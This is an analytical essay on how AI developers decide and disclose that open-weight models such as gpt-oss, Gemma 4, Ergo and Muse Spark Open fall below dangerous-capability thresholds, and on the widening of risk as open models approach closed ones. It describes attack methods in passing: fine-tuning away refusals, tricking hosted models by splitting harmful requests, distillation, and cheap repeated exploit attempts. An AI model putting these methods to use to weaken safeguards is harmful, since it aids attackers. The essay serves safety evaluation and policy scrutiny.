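Without a published evaluation, the next best evidence is how developers classified models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 came out in the spring, before Astra became OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity, so it did not have that rating. OpenAI probably treated it as High in biology, since it had treated the weaker ChatGPT Agent that way the year before.

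But even if GPT-5.5's High rating were confirmed, it wouldn't apply to Ergo. Amazon's thresholds differ from OpenAI's and from Anthropic's, which would apply to Opus 4.8. A rating also depends on tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, where two models with the same coding score can perform very differently.

The general scores are most informative about AI research. Ergo scored 24.5% on FrontierML and solved about a fifth of Amazon's longest tasks. A model that fails at most of this work can't fully replace human researchers, and current closed models are much better at it than Ergo. Amazon could reasonably conclude with little further testing that Ergo is below the AI research threshold.

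Coding scores indicate very little about Ergo's ability in biology. Amazon designed Ergo for programming and office work, so it may have seen less material on laboratory methods than a general assistant of the same size. But it can store far more facts than gpt-oss-120b, which already beat the expert baseline on one set of biology questions. Like gpt-oss, Ergo can only read text, which somewhat limits its help in a laboratory. Only a biology test would show which of these factors matters most.

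Ergo's scores are most concerning for cybersecurity. Weakness at long tasks was the main limit on gpt-oss's hacking ability, and Ergo is much stronger at them. It solved nearly three times as many of Amazon's longest tasks as GPT-5.5 did, and GPT-5.5 had sometimes completed a simulated attack on a company network in UK government tests. This doesn't prove that Ergo could do the same, because finding and exploiting security flaws takes knowledge that ordinary programming doesn't require. But an attacker can supply some of that knowledge through fine-tuning, which might help Ergo more than it helped gpt-oss.

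Most of Amazon's coding scores also count only a model's first attempt at each task, whereas an attacker working offline can make many. Amazon reports that Ergo takes an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 to do one of its software tasks. At that price, a hundred attempts to find a flaw in a piece of open-source code would cost $141.

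## How the companies reach and publish a below-threshold finding

OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, measured the result and published the scores before anyone outside the company could misuse the weights. The other four companies have not published comparable evidence for their open models, so readers mostly have to assume that Gemma 4, Phi-4, Nemotron 3 and Ergo are below the danger thresholds.

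Four of the five frameworks let a company assume that some models are below threshold, through a definition or a screening step. Amazon's framework has no such step, but it doesn't define the frontier models it covers. Most of the companies' open releases are therefore below threshold by default, though OpenAI chose not to rely on that default for gpt-oss.

The table compares one release, or one generation of models, from each company. For Ergo, "none found" applies to the first week after launch. Amazon's model cards may contain a short statement.

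| Company and model | Strongest evidence published | Dangers covered | Thresholds public? | Outside reviewers | Where the reasoning appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Worst-case test | Biology and cyberattacks (for AI self-improvement, OpenAI only removed the refusals) | In words, without pass marks | METR, SecureBio, Daniel Kang | Model card and research paper |
| Google, Gemma 4 | None found | None found | In words | None found | One sentence in the technical report |
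| Microsoft, Phi-4 | None found | None found | In words, from two months after the release | None found | None found |
| Nvidia, Nemotron 3 | Screening by definition | All, through one general statement | No capability thresholds | None found | One sentence in the framework |
| Amazon, Ergo | None found | None found | In words | None found | None found |

Months before it announced Nemotron 3, Nvidia wrote that it was not developing frontier models, so that statement can't be based on tests of the finished models.

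The companies have not published more safety evidence for more capable models. Ergo is the best of the five models at long software tasks, but the least has been published about its dangers. Google published hacking test scores for Gemma 2 but none for the far more capable Gemma 4.

The companies also treat uncertainty differently for hosted and open models. OpenAI considered uncertainty enough reason to put the hosted ChatGPT Agent under High safeguards, but companies have still released open models that nobody has publicly tested.

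### Three explanations for a missing test

A company that publishes no dangerous-capability results may have had no duty to test the model, may have tested it and kept the results private, or may have skipped a test that its framework required. Only skipping a required test breaks a promise. But a model that was exempt from testing can be just as dangerous as one the company should have tested but didn't, and in both cases the company may not know how dangerous the model is.

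OpenAI's documents rule out all three explanations for the larger gpt-oss model in biology and cybersecurity. They are less clear about gpt-oss-20b.

Google almost certainly didn't break a promise with Gemma 4, because its framework makes a full assessment optional for models well behind Gemini. Google's statement about giving Gemma 4 the same safety evaluations as Gemini is too ambiguous to show whether the company used that exemption or tested the models privately.

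Microsoft released Phi-4 before its framework existed, so the release could not have broken it. Phi-4-reasoning is harder to judge, because what the version then in force required depended partly on what Microsoft expected of a model. Microsoft's recent small models were most likely exempt under the 2026 version, though Microsoft may have tested them privately.

Nvidia's formal definition exempts Nemotron 3 from the stress tests for frontier models, but it doesn't exempt the largest model, Ultra, from the detailed risk assessment in Nvidia's ordinary process. Nvidia hasn't published such an assessment for Ultra, and its public documents don't show whether it did one.

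Amazon can't easily claim an exemption for Ergo, because it advertises the model as frontier. The remaining explanations are that Amazon tested Ergo without publishing the results or that it skipped the tests. Its earlier reports on its Nova models make unpublished tests more likely. The lack of published results is therefore more informative for Ergo than for Gemma 4. Judging companies by whether they keep their promises favors those with loosely worded frameworks, because their violations are much harder to detect.

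### Disclosure for closed and open models

Google and Amazon have published framework evaluations of their closed Gemini and Nova models, but nothing comparable for Gemma 4 or Ergo. OpenAI, by contrast, built the malicious fine-tuning method in its gpt-oss study specifically for an open release. Microsoft has published no framework grades for its open or closed models, and Nvidia has no closed flagship model to compare.

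A company's closed models are usually its strongest, so it is natural to test them first and write more about them. This explains much of the difference at Google, but it explains Amazon's case less well, because Amazon evaluated and reported on Nova 2.0 Lite, one of the lighter models in its range.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation requirements, provided they pose no systemic risk (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). The exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Publishing the weights of a small model can therefore reduce what the developer has to document, but the developer cannot withdraw them if it has misjudged the model's dangers.

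### Meta's closed Muse Spark and Muse Spark Open

Meta published a finding that a closed model was over a threshold before safeguards, then released the weights of a later model in the same series. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets thresholds by how much a model would contribute to specific threat scenarios that could end in catastrophe. In April 2026, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* applied these thresholds to the first Muse Spark, which Meta was hosting in its own assistant. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help with chemical or biological attacks, so it rated the model "high risk" in that area before safeguards.

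Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added systems to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards in place, it lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and launched the product. The deployed system refused 98.0% of requests on one biology test and 99.4% on one chemical agents test.

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as a later version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, evaluated it for the most severe risks, and found that it "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Meta published detailed results in the model card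 and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

The announcement doesn't explain how the model met those thresholds without the misuse detection and monitoring that Meta used for the hosted model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, from April, commits the company to the same standards for open, API and closed releases. To meet the same standards with fewer working safeguards, the open model itself has to be less dangerous than the hosted one.

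This could be true for several reasons. Meta may have removed hazardous knowledge from the model, or better tests may have shown that the original concern was exaggerated. Meta may also have changed its thresholds, since the October announcement refers to a "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" instead of the Advanced AI Scaling Framework used in April. Less reassuringly, Meta may have counted the extra refusal training as a sufficient safeguard. The announcement emphasizes this training and the "strong safeguards" it produced, but doesn't mention a worst-case test. Readers will need the detailed results to tell which explanation is right, starting with biology scores from a version of the model without refusals.

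Meta's April results also include an unnamed open model that did about as well as Muse Spark on questions about the hardest steps in making a weapon. The open model scored 56.3% on biological threats, compared with Muse Spark's 50.0%, and both scored 92% on carrying out an operation. At least one open model may therefore already have been high risk by Meta's standards in early 2026.

Cybersecurity is less of a concern. Meta rated the closed model "moderate or lower" in this area before taking safeguards into account. *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the outside firm Irregular, found that the model solved four of six hard or expert-level challenges at least once but couldn't complete an attack from start to finish. Muse Spark Open also seems weak at long technical tasks. In Amazon's tests, it scored 5.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 46.2% for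 Ergo.

Meta keeps its strongest models closed. When Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported the planned release in August, Muse Spark 1.2 was Meta's most advanced model on the market. By October, Meta had launched Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights it would not promise to publish, and the more capable models described in its *Muse Wonder* (2026). Kitson reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, cited security and performance as reasons for generally not opening the most advanced technology. Withholding the best model limits the danger but doesn't establish that the second-best model is below a threshold.

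### xAI's older Grok models and Anthropic's closed ones

xAI has published the weights of older Grok models while selling access to newer ones. It released Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter model without chatbot training, in March 2024, and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. The pages that accompanied the weights explained how to download and run the models but gave no dangerous-capability results. Waiting about a year, as xAI did with Grok 2.5, gives a company time to see how people misuse a hosted model. It doesn't reveal what they could do after fine-tuning it. xAI's risk framework from the same month is also poorly suited to open releases. One of its criteria for deployment is that a model answers fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and a user with the weights can train the model to answer all of them.

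Anthropic publishes no weights for its Claude models, including those it has found to be below its stricter safety level. It applied that level, which includes stronger protection against theft of the weights, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed it. In October 2025 it released Claude Haiku 4.5 under the lower of the two levels it was then using, but only as a hosted model. Withholding the weights avoids the risk of an open release that turns out to be a mistake and can't be reversed. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interests and prevents outside researchers from examining the weights or repeating a worst-case test without the company's help.

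### Independent ratings of disclosure

Outside groups have rated companies' transparency, but mostly for flagship models or training data. The summer 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* found that only three of seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The index grades each company as a whole, so Google DeepMind can get credit for its reports on Gemini even if it publishes nothing similar about Gemma.

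Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*, from December 2025, rates how much Amazon disclosed about its closed Nova models. Amazon met four of the first 25 indicators, which concern data and computing. It disclosed how it acquired and processed data, why it used synthetic data and whose computers it used, but not the size of the training data or the amount of computing.

Those two numbers matter for the thresholds because they help determine which laws apply. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, it would reach the European line of $10^{25}$ operations after

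$$\frac{10^{25}}{6\times(55\times10^{9})}\approx3.0\times10^{13}$$

tokens, or about 30 trillion. That is a plausible amount for a large model in 2026, so an outsider can't tell from Ergo's size alone which side of the line it is on. The same problem would make it hard to check an exemption under a framework like Microsoft's.

Developers that release a model's weights may still withhold details of its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Without that recipe, outsiders can't easily check a developer's assurance that it filtered out hazardous biology or hacking material.

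A required document can also be complete without being very helpful. AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026) evaluated Meta's public summary of the closed model's training data and gave it 72% for transparency and 48% for usefulness. Anyone rating below-threshold findings would also need to score the two separately, because a company could publish many pages of content-safety results without addressing whether the model can help build a weapon.

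### Matching effort to risk

The companies' best defence is that testing effort should match risk, because specialists' time is scarce. Many open models are obviously too weak to be dangerous, and the evidence so far mildly supports the companies. OpenAI's fine-tuning didn't push gpt-oss over the company's threshold, and comparisons with stronger Gemini models make Gemma 3's below-threshold finding convincing.

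Critics of current practice can accept this principle. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes levels of openness that depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety, which is also a form of proportionality. The disagreement is about who has to show that the risk is low. Under most of the five frameworks, a company can decide internally that it is low and say nothing, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was proportionate or careless.

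A short test could show how much more testing a model needs. The developer would remove the model's refusals, ask it a few hundred questions about each danger and compare each score with its threshold. Suppose Alder, the invented company, has a tiny model that answers 15 of Alder's 100 virology questions once its refusals are removed. The threshold is 70, so few people would ask Alder to spend weeks fine-tuning it. Alder Small, which answers 60, clearly needs the fine-tuning test.

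It is harder to say how large a margin a company needs before it can stop at the simpler test. For gpt-oss, adding a browser and specialist training after removing the refusals raised the four main biology scores by 2 to 9 points, so a 10-point margin would have been enough. But Phi-4 gained more than 50 points on mathematics benchmarks when Microsoft turned it into a reasoning model with a small amount of extra training. A model that hasn't had reasoning training needs a much wider margin than one that has.

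Outsiders could check whether a company's effort matched the risk if each open release came with a page or two of specific information. The company would name the version of the framework it applied and say whether the model was exempt and, if so, which definition, computing estimate or benchmark score exempted it. For each danger, it would report the model's result without refusals next to the threshold or the score of a model it has already assessed, or say that it ran no test. It would also say whether it tried fine-tuning, roughly what that cost, and who outside the company reviewed the work.

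Publishing this would cost very little compared with training the model, and most of it would not help an attacker. A company with good reason to keep a pass mark secret could show it to an outside reviewer before testing, then publish the reviewer's confirmation that the company kept to it.

Some of the results could come from public tests, which anyone with the weights can repeat. One candidate is WMDP, a test Nvidia recommends that consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Meta reported 88.4% for Muse Spark on the biology part, close to GPT-5.4's 88.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 90.1%. With scores this close, the test no longer separates the strongest models, so it couldn't show that a model like Ergo is below a threshold. It could still show that a small model is far behind, which is the claim companies most often make without giving the public evidence.

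## The argument that comparable models are already available

OpenAI defended the gpt-oss release partly by showing that other open models were nearly as capable in biology. Any developer can argue this way, even about a model that is over a capability threshold. The argument has three premises:

1. A release matters only for the danger it adds.
2. Attackers can already get models with comparable abilities.
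3. The tests behind the comparison are fair.

If all three are true, withholding the model achieves little, because an attacker would download a rival and do as much harm with it.

Wallace and colleagues write that they emphasized the comparison with already available models more than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little once a model's weights are public. That irreversibility could equally be a reason to emphasize absolute risk more, since nobody could withdraw the comparable models if they all turned out to be too dangerous.

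### Which frameworks allow the argument

Google states the argument most plainly. When a model has reached a misuse threshold, the company considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. If so, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google doesn't mention this comparison for models that could automate AI research. For those, its examples of relevant evidence are how well the safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how severe related incidents have been.

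OpenAI's exception for rivals' unprotected releases, Microsoft's grading process and possibly Amazon's thresholds also allow a model to be compared with what is already available. Nvidia's risk formula has no term for this. Outside these five companies, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* mentions weighing the technology's benefits but not comparing a model with its rivals.

None of the five frameworks rejects the argument outright. OpenAI and Google limit it by using fixed points of comparison, which don't change when a rival releases a model.

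### Successive small steps

The first premise is convincing for a single decision but less so for a series of them. If two models are equally useful to an attacker and one is already public, publishing the other changes little. But Wallace and colleagues warn that many small advances could carry open models to High or Critical.

Suppose the danger threshold is 100 and the best open model scores 80. Five developers then release models in turn, each scoring 4 points higher than the previous best. The fifth model reaches the threshold, but each developer could truthfully say its model was at most 5% better than one already available.

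The five developers might not notice the steps between models. OpenAI's test on faulty laboratory protocols has 108 questions. If each answer is treated as independent, two models that score around 28% have to differ by about 12 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. All five developers could therefore honestly report no significant difference from the best existing model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the margins of error on some of their tests make it hard to say whether two models are comparable.

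A fixed threshold solves most of this problem, because it bars the fifth developer from publishing a model that scores 100, however small the increase over the previous release. OpenAI applied such a threshold to gpt-oss and used the comparison with available models only as additional support. But if the fifth developer has no safety framework and publishes anyway, a sixth can point to that release and ask for an exception for a model that scores 104. OpenAI's exception requires that the release not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and an increase of 4 points may again look too small to matter.

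Developers could show the accumulation by measuring every release from the same starting date. In the example, the first developer would report that it had used 4 of the 20 points that separated open models from the threshold, and the fourth would report that only 4 points remained.

The comparison also does not show whether anyone judged the existing models acceptable. Few developers have published a worst-case test of an open model, so a company that cites a rival's release may be relying on a decision that nobody examined. The next company can then cite this company's model in the same way.

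### When similar scores hide different dangers

Two models can have similar general scores and very different hacking skills. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published tests of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In 41 attempts, Kimi K3 never wrote the most severe kind of exploit, which runs the attacker's own code on the target. The most capable models succeeded in about 20 attempts on average.

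The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be worse at hacking than its general scores indicate because of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its Claude models would contain few examples of that skill. A developer that cited Kimi K3's general scores to argue that a comparable model was already available could therefore have released a model much better at hacking.

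The same problem affects Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's next model, beats it on most of Amazon's tests, but AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ergo could therefore be better at hacking despite its lower coding scores, and Amazon would have to test both models at hacking to show that Ergo adds nothing to what is already available.

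Average scores can also hide complementary strengths. For example, an existing open model might succeed at the first step of a two-step attack 90% of the time and at the second 40% of the time, while a new model has the opposite strengths. Both average 65%, and either one alone completes the attack 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). Someone who uses each model for its stronger step succeeds 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the new model more than doubles the chance of success although its average is no higher. This is relevant to gpt-oss, which scored below two of three rival models on long-form biology questions but above all three at troubleshooting unpublished procedures.

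Hosted models are also poor comparisons, because developers can keep improving their defences. On a set of attempts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to estimate the most an attacker could get from the hosted model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless parts, but an attacker could get less from a model with better defences. An open model that matched a hosted one in ability could therefore add a lot of risk, and more as the hosted model became harder to misuse.

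The second premise is easier to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2025 for models no stronger than the best open ones. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the risky tasks it was given.

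### Cost, reliability and ease of modification

The gpt-oss study treated the models unequally, mostly in ways that worked against gpt-oss. But even a fair test can leave out much of what makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues give the example of how often a model makes things up.

Running costs vary widely between models of similar ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the price of a long simulated attack on a company network. At advertised prices, one run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. If two models each had a 1% chance of success per run, and the runs were independent, an attacker would need 100 runs on average with either model. Those runs would cost $8,500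 at the highest of these prices and $119 at the lowest.

Reliability matters most in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 32 steps in a row about 72% of the time, while a model with 95% accuracy per step does so only about 19% of the time. A test of single steps would show a difference of just four percentage points. In biology, a model that abstains when uncertain may be more useful than one that answers a few more questions correctly but gives fabricated answers to the rest, because a novice can't tell which answers are wrong and may spend weeks on a failed experiment.

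Scores also miss how easily an attacker can modify a model, which gpt-oss's small size and Nvidia's public training recipes both help with.

### What defenders and researchers gain

AISI warns that open models carry a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse, but it also describes their benefits. Organizations can run open models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

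Open models can also help defenders who lack access to the best closed ones. For example, OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, but a small software company outside that group could still use an open model to look for flaws in its own code.

But the claim that comparable models already exist applies to benefits as well as risks. If a new model adds little for attackers because they could use DeepSeek's, it also adds little for defenders, who could do the same. The remaining benefits come from things other than capability, such as a permissive licence or a trusted developer. Amazon's customers may care a great deal that Ergo is American, for example, while an attacker probably won't. These benefits are a good reason to release a model that is no more capable than existing ones, but they don't justify releasing a more capable one.

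Many benefits of open models also come from models far below the thresholds in safety frameworks. Mozilla describes East African farmers who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. Stricter rules for the most dangerous open models wouldn't affect these farmers.

A different reply is that even very capable open models have done less damage than people feared. In autumn 2026, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence of a major change. He concluded that if Mythos had been released openly in April, the result would have looked more like existing trends speeding up than a sudden jump in risk.

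A wave of critical software flaws then came to light in what became known as Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. He pointed out that finding an exploit is only one stage of an attack, and that much of the activity was people repairing software. That is fair, since someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it. But a few weeks is a short time to judge a model that people can use indefinitely. His argument also concerns hacking, where defenders can often repair the weakness, so it has little bearing on biology.

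Even if Lambert is right, a release that makes an ability openly available three months early gives defenders three fewer months to prepare. AISI values the gap between closed and open models because it gives defenders time to use the best closed models before attackers have unrestricted equivalents.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A finding that a model falls below a safety framework's threshold becomes less reliable as attack methods improve. It also becomes less important once a stronger open model appears, because attackers will prefer that model. The gap between open and closed models helps to show how soon such a model may appear.

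Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. This gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true gaps longer.

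The research group Epoch AI makes similar comparisons. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) covers general ability. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) covers hacking, at which GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists these findings alongside older and more specialized ones.

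| Estimate | Date | Ability | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General | 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
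| Raschka | December 2026 | General | 3 |

Estimates of the gap are mostly longer for hacking than for general ability, and it isn't clear whether the hacking gap is shrinking. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the top of AISI's newer range.

An open model may have come close to OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity about ten months after OpenAI considered every model it had evaluated to be well below it. OpenAI held that view when it released gpt-oss in August 2025, and first treated a model as High in February 2026. By June, according to AISI, GLM-5.2 matched the strongest closed models of February, including OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, on short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only a model from November 2025.

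### When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, without human guidance, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra met this threshold. It got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it also broke out of a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary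 user account.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. If open models stayed six to seven months behind in hacking, an open model would match Astra between early March and early April 2027. With AISI's wider range for the lag, the earliest date would be early January.

Raschka's three-month gap would have put it at the start of December 2026, but general scores seem to be the wrong guide here. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that Moonshot's model matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, so the gap was about five months when Moonshot published the weights. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

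If an open model did match Astra in the spring, a finding that some other model was below Critical would still be true, but readers could infer little from it about what attackers could do. OpenAI and Google could also consider using their exceptions for models as dangerous as Astra.

The projection could easily be too early. A model can match Astra's average score on an index without matching its best skill, and the difference can be large, since Kimi K3 didn't produce a single exploit of the most severe kind. GLM-5.3 has since done better. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used it to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. But GLM-5.3 could use those fixes to locate the flaws, while Astra can find unknown ones.

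Open developers may also choose not to close the gap. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured and reduced its model's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, although fine-tuning may restore some of that ability. Closed developers also have advantages. Astra's stronger refusals will make its hacking skills harder to copy through distillation, and *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training on user feedback.

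Open models could also match closed ones sooner. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models in its July study, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Mozilla calculates that the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up on that measure in about 11 months. A company with a strong closed model could also shorten the wait at any time by publishing its weights.
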